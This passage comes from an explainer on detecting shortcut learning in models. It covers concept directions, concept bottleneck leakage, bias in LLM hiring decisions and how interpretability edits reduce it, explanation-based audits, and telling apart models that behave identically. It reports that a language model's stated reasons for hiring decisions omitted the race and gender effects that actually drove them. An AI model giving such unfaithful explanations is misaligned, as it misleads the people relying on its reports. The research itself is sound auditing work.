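The firm may not need the best weights. Matton and colleagues also prove that any fixed weights, such as an equal split, rank applicants in the same order as the best predictor and so give the same AUROC. The probabilities may still be wrong, which matters if the firm wants to interview everyone above 60% but not if it wants the top ten.

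They tested the method on six language models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, they decided from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was gender. Matton and colleagues trained the models on data in which the shortcut strongly predicted the label, then reversed the association in the test data. These are the average AUROCs:

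| Method | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, no edits | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Weights estimated from the model | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| Model retrained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

An AUROC of 0.062 means that the unedited model ranked the solutions almost exactly backwards, because it followed the user's opinion. The estimated weights are based on the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text, which should be higher for combinations common in its training data. These weights worked when training covered both the input texts and the labels, but equal weights did better when it covered only the labels (0.945 against 0.814 on occupation). Matton and colleagues provide three label-free checks for choosing between estimated and equal weights.

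The method requires the auditor to know the shortcut and all its possible values, and to edit the inputs accurately. It also looks harmful to a firm whose test data all resemble its past cases. When the user's opinion predicted correctness as it had in training, the unedited model had an AUROC of 0.961 on the maths task, while averaging with equal weights had only 0.700. The "best" predictor here is the one that best predicts the label, so averaging over colleges would not correct any other error in the supervisor's notes.

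## Testing hiring models with concept directions

A model may infer an applicant's college from a line about its rowing team, even after someone has deleted the college's name. Investigators with access to the model's internals can change its activations instead of the application. If they can find how the model encodes a concept such as race, they can remove that encoding and see whether the decision changes, regardless of which clues in the text produced the encoding.

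### From examples to a direction

The activations that an input produces in one layer are a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A concept direction is a direction in that space along which a human-named concept varies. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes two ways to find one from a set of inputs that show the concept and a comparison set. A researcher can train a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, or can subtract one set's average activations from the other's.

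Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used the classifier method in TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV measures how sensitive a model's output is to movement along the direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for input x, h computes the score for a class from those activations, and v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. S(x) is how fast the score rises as the activations move slightly along v. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They kept only concepts whose TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5.

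The TCAV researchers found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in two widely used image classifiers, although nobody had trained the classifiers to recognise gender. They also trained networks on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions printed on them, some of which were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each had relied on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. The researchers had added the captions themselves, so this was easier than finding a shortcut nobody suspects.

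More recent work has found that the result can depend heavily on the examples. Take the heating firm's invented model that scores applicants by a₁ (1 for a correct diagnosis) and ignores a₂ (1 for Northgate). An investigator who looks for a Northgate direction by subtracting averages could get three different answers:

| Examples | Average with Northgate | Average without | Direction | Sensitivity |
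|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 past applicants | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| The 40 new applicants | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 |
| Equal numbers of all four kinds | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The model appears to reward Northgate in the first row and penalise it in the second, but only the third row is right. Repeating the first calculation with other random past applicants would give the same wrong answer every time.

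Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found this problem in a skin-cancer classifier. They pasted a microscope lens into melanoma pictures used only for auditing, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on the lens. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance of all the concepts tested. Two kinds of concept vector also gave it substantial importance. Their method, ICON, calculates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. It gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. ICON still measures what the layers encode, but a concept that explains a large share of the variance in the final layers is more likely to affect the output.

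Even a well-chosen direction can be a noisy measure of whether an individual word expresses a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found that many words labelled as expressing joy scored no higher on a joy direction than words unrelated to joy.

### Forcing decisions through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, have the concepts built in from the start. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that one part of the model predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and another predicts the label from those concepts. The heating firm could choose "diagnosed the fault correctly" and "has repaired boilers before" as its concepts. Northgate would then seem unable to affect the decision.

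But the first part usually produces a confidence score rather than a yes or no. Suppose it gives 0.95 to Northgate graduates who diagnosed the fault correctly and 0.90 to other applicants who did. Both scores count as "correct", but the second part can learn to treat any score above 0.92 as a sign of Northgate. This is called leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes it as a kind of shortcut learning. It can happen even when the concept predictions are accurate, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), so checking their accuracy would not expose it.

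*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 88%, the other 8 points must come from other information. A Λ of 0 is less informative, because a mediocre model could leak and still score below 80%.

Rounding each concept to yes or no reduces leakage, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc fix, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that weaker leakage remains. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage in two ways. One shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model uses their meaning. The other replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should not lower accuracy. An existing design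 that passes along continuous activations leaked strongly, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

A strict bottleneck can also make a model much less accurate, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out. This is a particular problem in hiring, because nobody can list everything that makes a good technician.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

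Ordinary language models have no concept bottleneck, and employers who use them often rely on instructions not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well such instructions work. They took 120 real information technology résumés (minus nine very long ones in most tests), added names and pronouns that signalled race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and had models decide whom to interview. The main models were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four whose activations outsiders can edit: Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B.

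Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the differences in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even after averaging over the four instructions, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

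One instruction explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. Given that instruction and the details about Meta, Gemini 2.5 Flash still selected Black candidates for interviews 10.8 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumés.

It was hard to predict which prompts would produce a gap. When the three commercial models answered only yes or no, the details about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but deleting it made little difference.

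Other studies have found gaps in the same direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models and found that the bias had reversed between model generations. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes scoring in favour of women as widespread. However, it cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions, so the wording of the task may matter.

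The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model made opposite decisions on the same résumé and gave explanations that would each look reasonable on their own. Its stated reason for accepting Tamika Williams was that her long experience outweighed the résumé's poor format. Its stated reasons for rejecting Todd Baker were the format and his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

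In another test, they used résumés without names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were two historically Black schools, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. All four were broadly similar in academic standing and region. Adding a line also avoided the changes of degree that spoiled the school-prestige edits tested by Arcuschin and colleagues. The four open models selected candidates from the historically Black colleges for interviews more often, by an average of 2.3 to 7.6 points.

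### Moving both groups to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove race and gender from the open models' activations. One earlier method of concept erasure trains a linear probe to detect a concept, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proved that this can fail. *LEACE* (2023) showed that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations, and gave a formula for making the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. *MidSteer* (2026) proved that deleting a concept direction does the same thing if the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations.

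Karvonen and Marks used a related method, affine concept editing. They calculated the directions from invented decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023, so the résumés in the test played no part. For each layer and each concept, the method has four steps:

1. Average the activations for each group, which gives r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by that activation's standard deviation σ, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. This is the whitened difference, (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε). Scaling it to length 1 gives the direction u.
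3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. Shift every new activation vector v so that its projection onto u equals the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

They applied these race and gender shifts at every layer and to every word or word fragment while the model read the résumé and answered.

As an example with only two activations, suppose that Black names produce average activations of (5, 5) and White names (1, 2), and that both activations have the same standard deviation. The difference is (4, 3), so u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages project onto u at 7 and 2, and the midpoint is 4.5. Suppose one résumé produces (6, 7) with a Black name and (2, 4) with a White name. These project onto u at 9 and 4, so the edit moves the first version back by 4.5 along u and the second forward by 0.5 to reach the midpoint. Both end up at (2.4, 4.3). If the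 model's score were the sum of the two activations, the versions would score 13 and 6 before the edit and both would score 6.7 after it.

Setting the projection to zero would also make the versions identical, but it would move them to (−1.2, 1.6), far from either group's average. In early experiments, this simpler edit badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, which sometimes could no longer give valid answers.

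The groups don't always end up in the same place. If the standard deviations were 3.2 and 1.8, u would be (0.6, 0.8), and the two versions would still differ by (1.12, −0.84) after the edit. A probe could tell them apart, although their scores would differ by only 0.28 instead of 7. LEACE would make them identical. Affine concept editing can therefore remove most of a model's reliance on race while leaving race partly encoded.

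### What the edit left behind

The table shows the racial gap in interview rates when names signalled race, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates.

| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | With details, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

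Karvonen and Marks report that, across all their tests, the average gap after the edit was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. Individual gaps can be larger than these averages because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For Mistral in the last column, the four instructions gave gaps of 3.2 and 1.8 points in favour of White candidates and 0.9 and 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates. The largest gap left under any one instruction was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B. With 222 decisions for each sex, that is a difference of 12 interviews, some of which may be due to chance.

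Most models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral dropped 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B dropped 0.5, Gemma-3 27B dropped 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B dropped 3.7.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. With the simple prompt, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. With the details about Meta, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral fairly well, since it accepted 45.5% of Black and 33.9% of White candidates before the edit and about 33% of each after. It doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B, which accepted 58.6% of Black and 48.3% of White candidates before the edit and about 67% of each after. Removing a preference for one group should not raise acceptance rates this much for both groups, so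 the edit probably changed something besides race.

### Was race the route from college to decision?

The college test shows how an edit can provide evidence of why a model relies on a feature. A model might favour Howard over Georgetown because of race, but also because of prestige, region or the subjects each college is known for. The race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these four colleges. Removing it should remove the college effect if the model was treating college as a sign of race, but not if it was responding to prestige or region. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal several things, and they regard the result of the edit as their strongest evidence that the model was responding to race.

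These are the average interview rates before and after the edit:

| Model | Historically Black colleges, before | Other colleges, before | Historically Black colleges, after | Other colleges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 82.9% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 57.9% | 50.4% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85.4% | 82.8% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.7% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 51.7% |

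Mistral provides the best evidence because its rates changed roughly as they would if the edit had removed a racial preference. Its rate fell by 11 points for the historically Black colleges and by only 2.4 for the others. In Gemma-3 12B, the rate rose by about 10 points for the historically Black colleges and 19 for the others, which reversed the gap. The edit may therefore have removed the college effect in Gemma by disturbing the model more generally.

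A natural check is to edit random directions and see whether the gap remains. Karvonen and Marks report no such comparison, but an earlier study shows that random edits can also reduce measured bias. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for race in a smaller model, Gemma 2B. They trained a set of 500 directions, out of 2,048, so that swapping activations along them had the same effect on admissions decisions as swapping the applicants' names. They then applied these directions to hiring decisions. Replacing each applicant's values along them with the average across races reduced their measure of bias by 63%. Removing 500 random directions reduced it by 46%, with a similar change in the overall acceptance rate. In the original admissions task, removing random directions reduced the measure to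 zero because the model then rejected everyone.

Karvonen and Marks edited only one direction per concept, so a random edit of the same size would probably do less. They also didn't choose the direction for its effect on the decisions. That matters because Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimising an edit can make almost any location look important. They were looking for where a language model encodes truthfulness. Simple edits worked much better on 16 components chosen by probing than on 16 random ones. Optimised edits often worked just as well on the random components, and for five of 24 random components, editing that component on its own matched retraining the whole model.

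The direction contains whatever the model infers from a Black or White name, which might include family income or social class as well as race. If the model also associates the colleges with class, the same edit could remove a class effect that looks like a racial one. An investigator could test this by finding a class direction from names of a single race and checking whether editing it changes the college gap too.

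The direction is less likely to include qualifications, because the scenarios varied the candidate's identity separately from the rest of the text. Separating an attribute from the task is much harder when the two are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that in such cases, any edit that makes the attribute linearly undetectable both in the whole population and among people with the same task label also destroys the linear signal for the task. They used LEACE to erase information about chest drains from the activations of models that read X-rays, and could still detect the drains among patients with the same diagnosis. The heating firm would face an extreme version of this problem. All of its past applicants who diagnosed the boiler correctly went to Northgate, so a Northgate direction computed from those records would also be a skill direction.

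An edit that fails to remove an effect would be weaker evidence than one that succeeds. When Nguyen and Tan rewrote their admissions prompt as a bulleted list, averaging along the directions they had learned from ordinary prose made the model reject nearly everyone. The model might encode race differently in the new format, so an effect that survives the edit could still depend on race.

### Only the concepts someone has named

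Karvonen and Marks looked for race and gender because employers already worry about them, and they treated each as having only two values. Their edits would not reveal a preference based on age, disability or having played lacrosse unless someone first collected examples of that trait. An automated search can suggest more concepts to test, but it can also miss a concept the model relies on.

ICON gives a partial warning by measuring how much of a layer's variance the named concepts don't explain. A large unexplained share could mean that the model relies on something missing from the list. It could also mean that the model has learned a legitimate skill nobody named, or encodes a named concept in a way a linear method can't detect.

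## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on Northgate College can edit the college out of an application, or remove a Northgate direction from the model's activations. One good test of that feature is enough to confirm the suspicion, but an auditor who has no idea what to suspect must search everything in the input, including properties nobody has a name for. Explanation methods seem to offer a way to do this, because they turn a trained model's behaviour into something a person can look at, such as a picture of which parts of an X-ray mattered. The person may then notice something odd.

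### Heat maps and influential examples

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, and a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Another variant, integrated gradients, starts from a blank image and gradually fades in the real one. Pixel i gets the score

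(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the way)

where xᵢ is the pixel's value in the real image and bᵢ is its value in the blank one.

Training-point ranking looks for the training examples that most affected a prediction. Retraining the model without each example in turn would usually take too long, so researchers estimate the effect with an influence function:

I = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's error on one example with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how the total training error curves around the parameters' final values. If I is negative, giving the training example more weight would reduce the error on the test example.

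*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) points out that a heat map doesn't show where in the training data the model learned to use a feature, and that a ranking of training examples doesn't show which part of an example mattered. Suppose the heating firm asks which past applicants most influenced the score of a Northgate graduate who diagnosed the boiler correctly. They would probably be other Northgate graduates who diagnosed it correctly, which wouldn't help the firm decide between the two rules.

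### Planting a shortcut and hiding it from the auditor

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations would warn an engineer who receives a finished model and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. The researchers trained models on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from the bones of the hand, grading arthritis in the knee, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. For each task, they planted a signal (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class.

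They checked that a model had learned the signal by adding it to new images and calculating a spurious score:

P(model predicts class j with the signal | it predicted another class without it)

where j is the class that had the signal in training. This is a counterfactual edit, so it measures reliance directly. If the tag switches 90 out of 100 hand X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a planted signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

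They then compared heat maps using an index of visual similarity. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range across four attribution methods.

| Heat maps compared | Better if | Signal | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious model on images with the signal, against a map of the signal alone | High | Tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
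| | | Blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Unknown signal: spurious and normal models on images without the signal | Low | Tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| | | Blur | 0.24–0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| False alarms: spurious and normal models on images with the signal | Low | Tag | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| | | Blur | 0.47–0.51 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.47–0.73 |

Someone who knew about the tag and looked at heat maps of tagged images would usually find it highlighted. Results were similar for the stripes, but the heat maps mostly failed to highlight the blur, even when the researchers knew where to look.

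A highlighted tag was also weak evidence that the model relied on it. On tagged dog pictures, the normal models' heat maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to a map of the tag alone, almost as high as the spurious models' maps. With plain gradients, the normal models' maps were more similar to it (0.76, against 0.71 for the spurious models). DeGrave and colleagues avoided this problem in their COVID-19 study by also swapping the highlighted markers between X-rays.

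The figures for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps gave no warning, yet for three of the four methods the similarity on tag models was only 0.32 to 0.42, so tag models and normal models did produce different maps. But two normal models might also produce different maps, and the engineer has only one model, so she would have to notice that its map looked wrong without another to compare it with.

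This comparison also assumes that she sees no tagged images, but in practice she might. If 5% of the images have a tag and she looks at 20 heat maps chosen at random, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one tagged image. She would still have to decide whether the tag mattered.

The other explanations had similar limits. TCAV, the concept-direction test described earlier, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it didn't detect reliance on the blur. When they tested only the bones that a radiologist would examine, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. The researchers also tried a tool that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and didn't work for stripes or blur.

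Training-point ranking could even be falsely reassuring. A common check is whether the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image. Spurious models did better on this check than normal ones, presumably because every tagged training image came from one class.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers told some of them about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

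| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew what to look for and had TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. The explanations were of some use to the others, since people with heat maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one even without a warning. But a median rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a model. The one-point difference also may not mean much, because people who had been warned but saw only predictions rated the spurious model a point higher than the normal one.

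*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a user study in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with uninformative explanations than with none.

### What a classifier can detect in the heat maps

The models in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study were a six-layer network and ResNet-50, both small by today's standards. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used even simpler images in their reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the person with a classifier to test whether explanations contain any information about an unknown shortcut, whether or not people can see it. Their subtitle, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations", is a reply to the title of Adebayo and colleagues' paper.

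For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones to recognise shapes. They generated explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

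On flat shapes, heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 and influential training examples scored 0.80 to 0.89. On three-dimensional shapes, heat maps scored 0.99 to 1.00, and they scored almost as high on images without a planted signal, from classes that had never had one. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would alert a person to a shortcut.

They also criticise the earlier study's measures. In a test with artificial heat maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect explanation, so someone who saw only the 0.965 could easily think the explanation was good. An EDS of about 0.5 would have made the noise obvious.

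The two papers are compatible, because a heat map can contain information that nobody can see in it. But a real auditor can't use the reply's method, because training the classifier requires planting the shortcut in one set of models and keeping it out of another, and so knowing what it is. The shortcut is "unknown" only in the sense that nobody points it out in each explanation. The heating firm couldn't train the clean models either, since every good technician in its records went to Northgate. If it had data that produced clean models, it could use one of those models instead. An auditor might train a classifier on many planted shortcuts and hope it recognised a new one, but Cardozo and colleagues tested each classifier on the signal it was trained on.

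*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical version that needs only two extra models. One learns to predict the label from data balanced for a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and the other learns to predict the attribute itself. The method divides each heat map into blocks and ranks the blocks by importance. If the audited model's ranking still resembles the attribute model's after the method subtracts what the balanced model explains, the audited model may be using the attribute. This can reveal where in the image a shortcut lies, but the auditor has to name the attribute first.

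### Sorting explanations automatically

Looking through thousands of heat maps one at a time is impractical, so a method called SpRAy groups similar ones. A person then checks each group for a strange decision rule. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) credits this approach with revealing shortcuts that the researchers had not specified in advance. The best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

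Delzer and Bender (2026) later had less success with SpRAy in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. They used it on nine versions of five small image datasets with strong shortcuts, and on four of them they couldn't get usable groups. In one of those four the shortcut was a visible watermark, and in another it was the colour cast of a hospital's slides. Some of the other versions took extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same groups.

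Other recent methods produce a list of candidates for someone to check:

- Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect the sounds that keep recurring in a classifier's explanations. One classifier relied on laughter to detect applause.
- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, for features that the model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, matching earlier findings.
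- *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training texts without their labels and propose superficial patterns, each with a small program that checks whether a text contains it. Counterfactual edits then test the candidates.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) suggests a warning sign that an auditor could use without knowing what the shortcut is. As the researchers made an injected shortcut more common in training, their method attributed less of the model's output to the real concepts in the images. These attributions closely tracked the accuracy lost to the shortcut (r = 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another). This is more hopeful than Adebayo and colleagues' result with the bones of the hand. But the researchers could compare 11 levels of the shortcut, while an auditor with one model would have to know what level of attribution is normal.

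### Covering up the part that matters

An auditor who can't say what the shortcut is may still know where the right evidence should be. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, used this knowledge to test models on chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. They covered either the lungs or everything except the lungs in the X-rays, and did the same in the eye photographs with the optic disc, which doctors examine for glaucoma. They trained a separate model on each version of the images and also tested models on versions not used in their training.

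The chest models did surprisingly well on images without lungs. Even when trained and tested on images missing a rectangle around the lungs, they had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. For pneumonia, the hardest of the five, a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUROC of 0.60. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only two of 35 cases, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

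The success of a model trained on images without lungs shows only that the dataset contains other clues, which a model trained on full images might ignore. Stronger evidence comes from models trained on full images, which did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone for all five conditions. Some of this difference could be a reaction to the unusual shape of the cut-out, and some signs of disease do lie just outside the lungs. Still, the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered the entire image.

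The same test found nothing wrong on the eye photographs. The AUROC was 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.68 on full images, 0.58 with the disc removed, and 0.44 with a whole rectangle around it removed. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that uses the disc, and heat maps also highlighted it.

But doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, with the size of the whole disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the mask's outline for only one class of images, the disc-only model's AUROC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The model was evidently sensitive to how much of the eye was visible, and may have been using disc size as a shortcut. A heat map highlighting the disc would look the same whether the model measured the cup or the disc.

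The heat maps for chest X-rays were more useful when the shortcut was a recognisable object. They showed that a model used pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, as evidence of an enlarged heart. On images without lungs, they highlighted patches near the edges that had no apparent meaning. Noise from a particular scanner might not show up in any one place. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) warns that attribution can also miss sensitivity to geometric changes.

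Masking also depends on knowing where the evidence is. The heating firm could delete the boiler diagnosis from its forms and see whether the model still picked the same people. Deciding what to delete from an ordinary résumé would be harder, because almost any line might be evidence of how well the person would do the job.

### What wrongly grouped examples share

A model's mistakes can also reveal a shortcut nobody has named. If a bird classifier labels a land bird as a water bird, anything the picture shares with pictures of real water birds, such as a lake in the background, may be a shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for such shared features in the activations just before the model's final layer.

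For each class, they collect examples that the model correctly assigns to it and examples that it wrongly assigns to it. They then look for a small set of K directions, the columns of a matrix A, and keep only the part of each example's activations v that lies along them:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

Training adjusts A so that s stays close to v and the final layer still makes the same prediction from s alone, whether or not that prediction is correct. Zheng and colleagues treat s as the shortcut and retrain the final layer to classify the full examples correctly but do badly when given only s.

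Unlike most earlier methods, this one doesn't need labels for the background or any other suspected proxy. It needs the correct class of each example, preferably in data the model hasn't seen. It brought little improvement on the training images of birds because the model already got most of them right.

With held-out data, Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds photographed on land, rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on the bird pictures. On chest X-rays, where the groups were combinations of race and sex, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, although average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. The best rival method without group labels reached 72.7%.

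Better accuracy doesn't prove that the method found the shortcut. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, retraining still worked better than with no directions. Even correct directions are just lists of numbers, and someone still has to work out whether they represent a lake, a chest drain or something nobody has thought of.

Finding shortcuts from a model's mistakes also depends on having labels that identify those mistakes correctly. Suppose the heating firm's model uses the correct rule, but the supervisor's notes favour Northgate graduates. According to the notes, the model is wrong about the 20 new applicants who diagnosed the boiler correctly but did not graduate from Northgate. These applicants share the correct diagnosis with those the model supposedly got right, so ShortcutProbe would treat skill as the shortcut and train the model to stop using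 it.

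## Telling apart two models that behave identically

ShortcutProbe needs examples that a model gets wrong, and the heating firm's 100 past applicants provide none. Suppose the firm has two trained models, one for the intended rule and one for the Northgate rule, and has lost track of which is which. To tell them apart, the firm has to look at how they reach their answers.

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, turned this situation into a formal problem in 2024. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if

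C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in the set

Two classifiers always agree on the ambiguous data available to an investigator, but only one reaches its answers in the intended way. The investigator can see both models' activations and must work out which classifier would be more accurate on all the inputs it might receive, including those where the two disagree.

In the hard version of the problem, the investigator has no other inputs from the task. The relaxed version adds unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers may disagree. The heating firm faces the hard version if it has only the 100 old applications, and the relaxed version if it also has the 40 new ones. Both versions allow general unlabelled text, such as the text a language model first learned from, but not a labelled case on which the classifiers disagree, because the label would show which classifier is right.

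Marks would prefer progress on the hard version, since investigators may lack many of the extra inputs. Sometimes collecting them is impractical. If every X-ray showing pneumonia came from one hospital and every healthy one from another, breaking the pattern might mean moving sick patients. In other cases nobody can supply the labels, because a model that reports what is true and a model that reports what its supervisors believe will give the same answer on every statement the supervisors can judge correctly. Where a few good labels are available, collecting them is probably the better plan, since Lee and colleagues needed only four.

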